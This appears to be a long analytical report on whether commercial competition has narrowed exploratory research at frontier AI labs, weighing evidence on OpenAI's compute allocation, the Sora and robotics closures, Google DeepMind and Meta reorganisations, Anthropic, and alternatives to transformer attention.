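This history refutes the strongest version of Stern's claim, that a lab in a race can't back anything unfamiliar. OpenAI committed to reasoning around the time ChatGPT made it a consumer company, and kept funding the work when experiments failed. But some of the work began before ChatGPT, when the commercial race was much weaker, so the example is better evidence that a racing lab will expand a promising project than that it will start one.

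The rewards were also smaller than Chen's argument requires. OpenAI released o1 about three years after hiring someone to work on reasoning, and DeepSeek publicly matched it about four months later. These dates understate OpenAI's advantage, since it had the method for some time before the release and, Chen would add, its researchers understood the neighbouring ideas better. But the rival lab in Brown's story could change direction once it had seen the product, and this kind of copying makes exploration less profitable in the two-lab game.

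The resistance Chen describes also has little to do with competitors. His colleagues' question about the machine that worked is an example of the trap March described, which can occur without rivals. Sutskever, who helped overcome that resistance, and Tworek, who led work on the reasoning models, have both since left OpenAI.

One success is also no evidence of how many other ideas a lab turned down. Suppose researchers propose 200 bold projects, each with a 2% chance of a breakthrough. A lab that funds 50 of them can expect one breakthrough, which would give it a story much like Chen's, but it can also expect to have missed three among the 150 it refused. Chen told Core Memory that the hardest decisions concern projects the company can't fund, but OpenAI has not published a list of those projects. His evidence is skewed towards ideas that won, and the investors' evidence has the opposite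 bias.

Research on reasoning was not sure to succeed, but it departed only partly from the existing method. It combined reinforcement learning with language models, and OpenAI already had experience with both. This research therefore doesn't rebut Joël-Carbonell's complaint about the lack of work outside language models.

Chen's account of 2025 is also less bold than his general argument. He said OpenAI's research was not aimed at catching up with other labs. But he also said the company had spent the previous half-year strengthening pre-training, the oldest part of its method, and that its models could now compete with Google's new Gemini 3.

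### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for concentrating on one kind of method comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of more computation eventually outperform others by a large margin. Researchers like to build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile, computation keeps getting cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it overtake the systems built on researchers' understanding.

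Sutton's examples come from several fields. Many computer chess researchers had tried to encode what people know about the game, and were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Much the same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features. Sutton wrote that search and learning are the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving with more computation.

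A lab that accepts this will be suspicious of a new design whose advantage depends on a researcher's insight into how minds work. In an example directly relevant to AMI Labs, Brown told Latent Space that he thinks language models already form a model of the world as they grow, and that nobody needs to build one in explicitly. He once insisted that AI systems needed a separate way to represent other agents, but he changed his mind as larger models developed an understanding of other agents on their own.

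In Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, an April 2026 interview, Pachocki said that OpenAI applies a similar principle to its budget. The company reserves a large part of its compute for the methods that scale best. He admitted that this is not always the most efficient use, because the same compute could slightly speed up many smaller projects. But he said that a lab that keeps diverting compute to such projects spreads itself too thin to do what matters most. Managers therefore ask whether they understand a method, whether it will scale, and whether later work can build on it.

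Sutton's essay supports today's labs less strongly than its popularity suggests, because it recommends methods that scale without saying that the current one scales best. In his examples, most researchers were on the wrong path, and the breakthrough came from an opposing approach. A manager of a chess project in 1990 who concentrated resources on the majority's method would have chosen the one that lost. Sutton also wanted systems that can discover as people do, "not which contain what we have discovered". Ineffable Intelligence's plan to build systems that learn mainly from experience fits that goal rather well, but pre-training on human writing does not.

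A newer argument for concentration doesn't depend on history. Pachocki said the quality of OpenAI's current models had become a determining factor in the pace of its research, because the models now do so much of the work. Improving them can therefore also speed up exploration. If a lab spends the first four months of a year on its main model, it has eight months left for new ideas, and it comes out ahead if the better model makes that research more than 1.5 times as fast. The argument is plausible, but the same calculation will look attractive again next year, and a lab that always improves its tools first never gets to the new ideas.

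### Why a small experiment can mislead

Ideas that help a small model often work less well in a large one. Suppose a small model built in the standard way makes 100 mistakes on a test, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 20% of the remaining mistakes. A new design makes only 90 mistakes at the small size, but each tenfold increase removes only 16% of them.

| Compute, relative to the small model | Mistakes, standard design | Mistakes, new design |
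|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 |
| 10 | 80 | 76 |
| 100 | 64 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 41 | 45 |

A university group that could afford only the first row would report a 10% improvement, but a frontier lab that adopted the design would end up with a worse model. This is a good reason for large labs to distrust small-scale results, and it may explain some of the refusals that departing researchers complain about.

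An experiment can be informative without reaching full size, though. Over the first three rows, the new design's lead shrinks from 10 mistakes to about 4 and then to almost nothing. A researcher who could afford to go up to 100 would see this trend at a hundredth of the cost of the largest run. If progress is as smooth as in this example, a moderately rich lab can test an idea quite well.

Smaller tests fail more badly when an idea does nothing without a capable model. Brown thinks this was true of reasoning, and told Latent Space that training GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, to reason would have gained almost nothing. People had tried asking very small models to work step by step and had seen little benefit, while larger models did improve. He said a pigeon could think about chess for a thousand years without getting better at it. Nobody with access only to small models could have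 found out that reasoning was worth pursuing.

Even so, a small team can do the work once the large model exists. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei said three people formed the core of the team behind the company's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their final push lasted a couple of months. They relied on colleagues who handled pre-training, reinforcement learning and the running of large models, so the example partly supports the case for large labs. It also suggests that a large lab could support many more such teams.

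### What concentration delivered in 2026

The main method has produced large gains this year. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a newer version of its reasoning test, in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for the company's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The software around the model therefore accounts for part of the perfect score, but even 70.3% is a large rise in eight months.

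AI has also settled long-open questions in mathematics and computer science. An internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* noted. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to The New York Times' *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and said one of its models had found the central idea without human help.

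In January 2026, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint reported that many top AI researchers thought language models had hit a dead end, which the leading companies disputed. So far, these results favor the companies' view. But they don't wholly support the case for concentration, because the long reasoning that today's models use was the unpopular alternative a few years ago.

The results also can't show what a different division of resources would have produced. Judging that requires comparing the last part of the money spent on the main method with the same sum spent elsewhere. OpenAI's charts for o1 show accuracy rising steadily when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain takes several times as much compute as the one before. On the invented curve for the standard design above, a lab that moved 10% of its compute to other ideas would make only about 1% more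 mistakes. A lab that moved 70% would make about 12% more, and would need more than three times its remaining compute to catch up. Pachocki's worry about spreading resources too thin applies much more to the lab that moved 70%.

Duplicated work is another reason to think the labs could have spared some resources for other research. Two companies reached the same result on 3-SAT within weeks of each other. An independent second proof has some value, but much less than the first. Dasgupta and Maskin's model predicts this kind of overlap when rivals choose similar projects.

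### Sutskever's age of research

Sutskever, one of the people Chen credits with the reasoning bet, now runs a neolab, Safe Superintelligence, and thinks the industry has concentrated on scaling for too long. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that AI had an age of research from about 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Companies loved scaling, he said, because it was a low-risk investment. More data and compute reliably gave a better model, whereas researchers told to discover something might find nothing. In his view, everyone began to do the same thing, and the field ended up with more companies than ideas.

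He said this should change because the supply of text for pre-training is finite and models still generalise far worse than people do. He compared models to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming by practising for 10,000 hours, but who is likely to have a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100. He said a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything.

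Sutskever also disputed how much compute exploration needs. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, used two graphics processors. No experiment in the 2017 transformer paper used more than 64, which he reckoned equalled about two of today's. Patel replied that the transformer became famous only as people validated it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a small lab with 50 ideas could tell which one was the next transformer.

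Sutskever answered that his company, which had raised $3 billion, was less outmatched than it looked, since larger labs spend much of their money on serving customers and developing products. Patel pointed to estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever said that money was spread across many kinds of work. If OpenAI divided $5.5 billion equally among the roughly 300 projects Chen mentioned, each would get about $18 million, while a neolab that put $500 million a year into five ideas could give each one $100 million. But OpenAI ranks its projects rather than dividing its compute equally, so the neolab can outspend it only on ideas that OpenAI ranks low.

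Chen told Latent Space in June 2026 that scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and compute, have held over almost ten orders of magnitude, and that he saw no reason for them to stop. He said people have repeatedly declared pre-training finished, and each time better engineering or a new idea has removed the obstacle. Ashu Garg, an investor at Foundation Capital, told the Journal that most neolabs would produce something only slightly better than existing models, which would not be enough.

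The results of 2026 support Chen's view of how far the current approach could go. They are less decisive about Sutskever's deeper complaint, that models learn inefficiently, because a model can score very high and still need far more practice than a person. He expected a system that learns as well as a human to take 5 to 20 years, and one good year for the existing method doesn't contradict that.

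Chen also told Latent Space that there are probably not many new bets left for people to make before models can do research themselves. If so, a lab might reasonably finish the model first and let it look for alternatives. But automated researchers may all look in the same places. Sutskever told Patel that models from different companies are so alike because they learn from the same data, and he expected diminishing returns even from copies of himself. He suggested having AI agents compete on a problem while they can see one another's work, so that each has a reason to try something different.

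## What the labs have cut and what they have kept

Mark Chen says OpenAI does a great deal of exploratory research, but several former employees disagree. A research budget broken down by topic would settle much of the argument, but no frontier lab publishes one. The public record consists of leaked memos, anonymous interviews, reorganisations and a few cost figures that companies prepared for investors. This record is fullest for OpenAI, which may seem to have cut the most only because outsiders know the most about it.

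### Requests for compute at OpenAI

The most detailed account is a Financial Times story from February 2026, which drew on ten current and former OpenAI employees. According to the version in The Irish Times, researchers must apply to top executives for computing "credits" and access to the company's technology before starting a project. Other large tech companies have similar systems. In the months before the story, researchers working outside language models had requests refused or received small allowances. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected because their projects seemed less relevant to ChatGPT. One person said OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year.

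The story is good evidence of deprioritising because it describes a change over time in what one lab was willing to fund. But the division it describes is between language models and everything else. It reports no cuts to agents or interpretability, so it supports Joël-Carbonell's complaint better than it supports Stern's list.

Two of the former employees blamed competition directly. One said the cut-throat race to have the best model every quarter pushes companies to do what they know best. Another said Google and Anthropic had stronger models, which made slowing down riskier for OpenAI. Ten people are a small sample, and reporters probably find unhappy employees more easily than contented ones. Still, several of the ten described the same pattern of refusals. In the reply the newspaper printed, Chen rejected the general picture but did not address the refused requests.

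The story also named three people who had left over the change in strategy, but only Jerry Tworek's departure fits the argument about exploratory research. Andrea Vallone led research on how OpenAI's models should behave. Two people said the company had given her an "impossible" task, protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. She went to Anthropic, which is in the same race. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested that OpenAI's economic research was turning into promotion for the company. These complaints are serious, but they concern safety and independence.

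### Tworek's dispute with Pachocki

Tworek, who had been at OpenAI for seven years, said he was leaving to do kinds of research that were hard to do there. People close to him told the Financial Times that he had asked for more compute and staff to work on continual learning, that the company's leaders had refused, and that the disagreement had ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. People familiar with the dispute added that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's particular scientific approach and thought the existing architecture, built around language models, was more promising.

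A chief scientist at a company with no rivals could have made the same objection. Chen also credits Pachocki with pushing for reasoning models when colleagues saw no need for them, so Pachocki did not habitually reject unpopular ideas.

Competition could still have been the reason for the refusal. Suppose a lab without rivals would fund a project of this size if it had at least a 5% chance of success, and the race raises that threshold to 15%. If Pachocki gave Tworek's approach a 1% chance, he would have refused in either case. If he gave it 10%, his scientific doubts would have been sincere, but he would have refused only because of the race. Nobody has reported what odds Pachocki gave it or how much compute Tworek wanted. The dispute is therefore good evidence that even a vice-president with a major success behind him could fail to get resources for an alternative, but it is weak evidence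 about the reason.

### Chen's 300 projects

Chen told the Financial Times that long-term research took most of OpenAI's compute, and mentioned hundreds of bottom-up projects that explored questions "beyond any single product". Many of these projects may still be about language models.

Chen had described the system in more detail in December 2025, when OpenAI's research group had about 500 people. He told Core Memory that every one to two months he and Pachocki go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one as well as they can, and rank them. He said they needed to know what the core priorities were, and that they communicated these partly through how they allocated compute. He also said that more compute went into exploration than into training the finished model.

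Three hundred projects for 500 people averages fewer than two people per project. Some of the 300 are the main models, which need large teams, so many others must be very small. This is some evidence of variety, because it would be hard to run so many projects in a lab where everyone did the same thing. But a list of projects doesn't show how different they are, and 50 experiments on slightly different training data would count as 50 projects.

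Frequent ranking also makes it harder for slow projects to keep their compute. A project that needs a year to show results has to get through between 6 and 12 rankings. If its chance of keeping its compute is 90% each time, its chance of lasting the year is 53% with six rankings and 28% with twelve. Even if the two leaders spent a full working week on the spreadsheet, they would have only eight minutes per project. With rankings this frequent, slow projects need deliberate protection. Chen may provide it, since he knows that research involves long runs of failure and has compared managing researchers to coaching contestants through bad days.

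Chen said that a good leader makes the priorities clear and that other work has to be "clearly number two". A former senior employee seems to have been describing the same policy when they told the Financial Times that researchers outside the main bets always felt like second-class citizens.

### What Epoch AI's estimate can and can't show

Epoch AI made the best outside estimate of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024. It started from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors, which put the year's spending at $3 billion for training models, $1.8 billion for running them for customers, and $1 billion for research. The $1 billion was only part of the cost of research compute, because OpenAI spread that cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research compute used in 2024. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion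 for research and development.

Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs of the released models. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price of a chip. It used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 an hour. The lowest figures together give about $130 million and the highest about $1.2 billion, though the actual cost is unlikely to be at either extreme.

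Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that all the final runs together took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute, or just under $500 million, while about $4.5 billion went to everything else. The estimate is rough, but the conclusion that final runs took a minority of the spending is fairly safe, because even a GPT-4.5 run costing $1.2 billion would have been less than a quarter of the total. Chen's remark that exploration takes more compute than training the finished model is very probably true, if exploration means everything before the final run.

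Besides scaling experiments and synthetic data, though, the $4.5 billion includes models that OpenAI never released and possibly early work on models that it released later. Epoch could not separate basic research from the rest. OpenAI's own labels are little help, since nobody outside the company knows how it distinguishes research from training. Even the size of the research category depends on Epoch's guess about how many years OpenAI spread the cost over. Research took 40% of the $5 billion if OpenAI used two years, or half of $6 billion if it used three.

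Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6% of spending on research and development compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, the two Chinese companies. A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from others what works, and MiniMax's higher share fits that idea. Z.ai's share, however, is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to support a conclusion about followers. But if Z.ai can spend seven-eighths of its research and development compute on work other than final runs, a similar share at OpenAI isn't evidence of unusual originality. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so their share of the actual computation is smaller than their share of spending.

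Fast growth may also help to reconcile Chen's account with that of his critics. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A team whose share fell from 9% to 5% would therefore have had about $450 million of compute in both years.

### The code red

In the Core Memory interview, released on 1 December 2025, Chen said a lab should not get caught up in the competitive dynamic. On the day it came out, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" over ChatGPT. Two weeks earlier, Google had released Gemini 3, which had beaten OpenAI's best model on several tests.

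Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and better at adapting to individual users. An Associated Press story in Newsday said that advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse would have to wait. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) also mentioned a delay to autonomous agents. Citing further details obtained by the Wall Street Journal, Tangermann reported in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that Altman wanted to make better use of signals from users and to top LM Arena, a leaderboard on which people choose the better of two models' answers.

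This is the clearest link in the record between a rival's release and a change in what a lab's staff did. The staff shifted towards refinement, as the investors would expect. But most of the delayed work was on products such as advertising, which is not exploratory research. The delay to agents is more relevant to Stern's list, although a shopping agent is closer to a new feature than to a new research direction.

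OpenAI's executives described the alarm as routine. Chen said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had done this before when it wanted to concentrate on one topic. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said at a conference that it was "a way of forcing company focus", which mattered because OpenAI's staff and projects had grown so much, according to Fortune (2025). Repeated alarms might do lasting damage to long-term research, even if a temporary one need not, because the same slow projects would be delayed each time.

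### Side quests

The changes of 2026 were more permanent. In March, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the company would concentrate on coding and business customers. *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* (Arámburo, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman and Chen were looking at which areas to "deprioritize", the same word Stern used six weeks later. Chen's involvement suggests that the review could reach research as well as products. Simo warned against being "distracted by side quests", and OpenAI's leaders cited Anthropic's rise as a "wake-up call", Quartz reported. OpenAI had already dropped its plan to offer shopping directly in ChatGPT, according to Peers in *OpenAI, Musk and Focus*.

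The next cut came on 24 March, when OpenAI announced that it was closing its video app, Sora, six months after launching it. It also ended developers' access to the model. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives wanted the compute for coding and business products built on a forthcoming model, as summarised in Futurism's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*. OpenAI spoke of "disciplined focus" in how it applied its compute. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said the company had to make "hard choices" about capacity, according to City AM's *OpenAI sharpens its focus as Sora falls and funding web tightens*.

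Sora was also doing badly. Its downloads fell by about two-thirds between November 2025 and February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Why OpenAI is shutting down its viral AI video app Sora*. It used an estimated $1 million of compute a day, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Particle.news' *OpenAI Leaders Kevin Weil and Bill Peebles Leave as Company Narrows Focus*. That would be $365 million over a year, under 1% of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026. If chips are scarce, the saving matters more than its small share of the budget, because a lab can't quickly buy more chips. But even without competitors, OpenAI might have closed an expensive app that people were losing interest in.

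After the app closed, the Sora team was expected to shift its research to robotics and world simulation, which means building models that capture how the physical world behaves. That work is closer to LeCun's interests at AMI Labs than a social video feed is. The move would have made the team's research more exploratory, but its leader, Bill Peebles, left within weeks of the closure.

Kevin Weil, who ran the group that applied OpenAI's models to science, announced his departure on the same day as Peebles, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). A spokesperson said OpenAI was breaking up Weil's group to move its work closer to the teams that build the core models, products and infrastructure. This may be a cut or only a reorganization. The number of people still working on science a year later would be a fair test, but OpenAI hasn't published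 it.

OpenAI has since reconsidered its withdrawal from video. According to The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, continued with their own video models after OpenAI withdrew. All three compete with one another, so competition alone can't explain why only OpenAI stopped. One difference is that Google had far more money. If OpenAI returns to video partly because its rivals stayed, competition will have helped revive a line of work that it had earlier helped to end.

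### Two closures of the robotics team

OpenAI has closed a robotics team twice, once when it faced little commercial competition and once when it faced a great deal, which allows a rough comparison. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) recounts both closures. The first came in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, when OpenAI was turning to very large language models. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, later explained that there was too little data from robots and that other methods offered a more efficient route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. So the lab gave up a direction outside language models for technical reasons before the present race began.

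OpenAI started a new team in 2024 and disbanded it in November 2026. The researchers joined the main research group under Chen, and the engineers working on hardware and applications joined a larger organisation under Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The decision seems to have been recent, because OpenAI had booked a stand at a robotics conference that week and left it empty.

The company gave a scientific reason. At the start of the year, its researchers had expected to build robotics on video models such as Sora, but they then found that general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly. Guanya Shi, who studies robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, took the move to mean that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". If he is right, robotics will benefit from every improvement in the main model, and a separate team would only duplicate work. OpenAI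 says it is still developing a humanoid robot, and Altman hopes to demonstrate it in 2027.

Money may also have played a part. OpenAI reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter, and Shao describes a company under pressure to control costs and look focused before a possible stock market listing. A race intensifies this pressure from investors, but an unprofitable company would face it anyway.

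It is unclear what the reorganisation will mean for robotics researchers who think robots need a different kind of model. When they had their own team, its leader could argue for their idea. Now they belong to the group whose main model competes with that idea, and Chen and Pachocki will rank their project against improvements to that model. This will prevent a lot of wasted effort if the general model is better for robots, but if it is only better so far, the lab will find it harder to discover its mistake.

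### Google DeepMind

Google used to have two large AI research groups that worked separately, DeepMind in London and Google Brain in the United States. In 2023, after ChatGPT had caught the company off guard, chief executive Sundar Pichai merged them into Google DeepMind, according to NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role*. In Letina's model, a merger reduces the variety of projects. Competition between companies led to this merger, so competition may have reduced the variety of projects inside Google.

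The merged lab's main task became Gemini, Google's family of language models. Gemini 3 was ahead of its rivals in late 2025, but Google then fell behind. It presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026, promised it for June, and still hadn't released it in early August. Three engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritise coding, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). One of them said that Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. None of the engineers quoted blamed long-range research. Coding has since become a "big focus" inside the lab. Another engineer said that when something at Google underperforms, the usual response is a large reorganisation and a "reallocation of compute and priorities".

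Many well-known researchers left Google DeepMind during the year. David Silver left in February, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. In June, Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic. Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also joined Anthropic. On 5 August, Demis Hassabis stepped down as the lab's chief executive, and Jeff Dean announced he was leaving Google with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop.

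The employees who spoke to Nolan gave reasons for the departures other than narrow research. Rivals were offering a lot of money, people were frustrated at being behind, and some wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies went public. One engineer had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time. More than 580 Google employees also signed a letter against a contract that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, and Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) noted that several people had publicly resigned over it.

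Dean's view is closer to the investors' argument. He said that working outside a public company would free his team to make choices that aren't purely in a company's financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). But his company will start by automating machine learning experiments, which OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to do, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a founding investor.

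Hassabis's move could affect long-range research more. He became chairman of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, with few direct reports. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took charge of both Gemini and frontier research and reports to Pichai, so one executive is now responsible for the next release and for work that won't help it. In memos published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a way for Hassabis to concentrate on AGI and science. Google also told Nolan that the lab would keep its research autonomy. Arjun Kharpal of CNBC, quoted in The Week's *Google* (2026), thought the reshuffle pointed to a shift from moon shots to making money from AI, but only later budgets could show who is right.

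Google DeepMind still has more visible long-range work than OpenAI. Kahn (2026) reported in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* that the lab keeps a large team on fundamental science and has built an "AI scientist" to assist researchers in several fields. Pichai's memo mentioned new results in robotics. Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, continues under Hassabis, though its research has a commercial aim. Kahn nevertheless described a sense that science mattered less to DeepMind than it had just before ChatGPT, but he gave no figures for staff or compute.

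Some of the surviving projects have also changed in character. AlphaFold was a specialised system for one scientific problem, while the AI scientist runs on Gemini. OpenAI made a similar change in robotics. Both labs are applying their models to more subjects while relying more heavily on one kind of model.

Google can also go without the best model for a while. Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, told Nolan that having the best model was close to existential for OpenAI and Anthropic, but that Google could do well without it because of its chips, cloud business and products. If competitive pressure narrows research, it should narrow Google's the least. Google has kept its video and science work, which fits that prediction, but its wealth would explain this just as well.

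### Meta

Meta's research group, FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), began in 2013 with Yann LeCun as its first director. Its researchers worked on many subjects with no immediate use in products, including the world models that LeCun preferred to language models. Meta's Llama language models became more important to the company as the race developed, and the fourth version disappointed many developers in April 2025.

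Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg responded with a reorganisation. Meta invested more than $14 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It also tried to hire researchers from its rivals. Chen told Core Memory that Meta had approached half of his direct reports and that all had declined.

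In October 2025, Wang told staff that Meta was cutting about 600 jobs from the new organisation. The cuts affected FAIR and teams working on AI products and infrastructure, but spared TBD Lab, the small group building the next language models. Wang said the reason was that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. In November, LeCun said he would leave at the end of the year to start the company that became AMI Labs.

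Of all the labs' decisions, this one most closely matches the investors' story. Meta released a weak model, spent heavily to catch up, then cut fundamental research while sparing the language-model group. But Meta didn't say how many of the 600 jobs were at FAIR, so the depth of the cut to research is unknown. LeCun, who doubted language models, also had a scientific disagreement with Meta's new leaders, much like the one between Tworek and Pachocki.

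Meta's position had improved by August 2026. Hill-Smith told Nolan that its models ranked above Google's strongest released models. The new researchers and spending on compute probably account for most of the improvement, and nobody has shown that the cuts at FAIR contributed.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's success is part of the reason OpenAI narrowed its focus. Anthropic sells a smaller range of products, which in 2025 included no equivalent of Sora or DALL-E. It did especially well with Claude Code, a tool for programmers. Cowork uses the same technology to let other office workers hand over tasks such as drafting documents. When Simo told her staff to drop side quests, she was in effect asking them to organise OpenAI's business more like Anthropic's. Sora might still be running if Anthropic had pulled ahead with a video app, because competing companies can become alike by copying whoever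 is winning, even when nothing in the market forces them to.

Anthropic has few products to close, so the lack of reported cuts there doesn't prove that its research is broad. Its work beyond its products is better evidence. It has a well-known interpretability team, and its hiring of three people from AlphaFold suggests an interest in science. But hiring scientists doesn't necessarily mean exploring new methods. According to Kahn, Jumper was already intrigued at Google by using language models as scientific tools, and he could pursue that at Anthropic without departing from the company's main method.

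Anthropic therefore does research that isn't tied to a product, despite its narrow product range. Outsiders don't know whether it spends much on alternatives to language models. Epoch AI's figure of $4.1 billion for training models in 2025 isn't broken down by topic, and no public dispute like Tworek's has shown what research Anthropic refuses.

| Lab | What it cut | What it kept | Stated reason | Quality of evidence |
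|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research compute | Requests from researchers outside language models; some unrelated projects | About 300 ranked projects; reasoning and pre-training | Clear priorities; Chen denies a retreat from long-term research | Fair: ten insiders and a named reply, but no figures by topic |
| OpenAI: Sora | The video app and developers' access | Research on world simulation and robotics, at first; later a plan to revive Sora | Scarce compute, needed for core products | Good on the closure, fair on the reasons |
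| OpenAI: robotics | The separate team, in 2020 and again in 2026 | Robotics research within the main research group | Too little data in 2020; general models can run robots in 2026 | Good on the reorganisation; no figures for staff or compute |
| Google DeepMind | No confirmed closure; reports that science has lower priority | Science team, AI scientist, robotics, video | More attention to Gemini, AGI and science | Good on departures, weak on research budgets |
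| Meta | Jobs at FAIR, among about 600 in its AI organisation | TBD Lab and its language models; a smaller FAIR | Faster decisions | Good on the total, poor on FAIR's share |
| Anthropic | No reported cuts | Coding products, interpretability, some scientists | None needed | Poor: little is public about how it divides its research |

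## New architectures

New architectures come first on Stern's list, and Jerry Tworek wanted to work on them when he left OpenAI. Many proposed alternatives to the transformer change only its attention mechanism, because attention takes a lot of computation on long texts.

### Attention and its cost

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. When a transformer processes a token, it can use information from earlier tokens directly instead of relying on one compressed memory of the text, as Raschka explains in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*. The model scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, turns the scores into weights, and uses them to average the information it has stored for those tokens. In "The river burst its bank", a high weight on "river" helps the model interpret "bank".

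In a text of 1,000 tokens, each token has about 500 others before it on average, so the model makes about 500,000 comparisons. In a text of 10,000 tokens, each has about 5,000 before it, which makes about 50 million comparisons. A text ten times as long therefore needs about a hundred times as many comparisons, and the model repeats them in every layer.

The total computation rises more slowly at first, because the rest of the network handles each token separately. If attention takes 5% of the work at 1,000 tokens, it takes about a third at 10,000 and 84% at 100,000. This mattered little when people typed short questions into a chatbot, but reasoning models and agents produce very long texts. The model also stores information about every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text.

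### Replacing attention with a fixed-size memory

Linear attention avoids most of this computation by keeping a running summary of the text the model has processed. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains that the summary has a fixed size, so ten times the text needs only ten times the computation. According to IBM's *Hybrid thinking*, state-space models similarly process one token at a time and update an internal state. The best known is Mamba, by the academics Albert Gu and Tri Dao.

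The drawback is that a fixed-size summary has to leave things out. A transformer asked to quote a contract's third clause can look back at the exact wording, but a model with a fixed-size summary can quote the clause only if the summary already contains the wording. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) found that linear attention roughly matched ordinary attention on most tasks but was worse at retrieving information from a text. IBM noted that early Mamba models were weaker at learning a task from a few examples in the prompt.

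Models that use no ordinary attention have also stayed small. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), the main ones, Mamba, Hyena and RWKV, have fewer than 15 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The language models in the Mamba and Hyena papers were trained on texts of at most 2,000 tokens, far too short for the saving from dropping attention to matter much.

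### Hybrids

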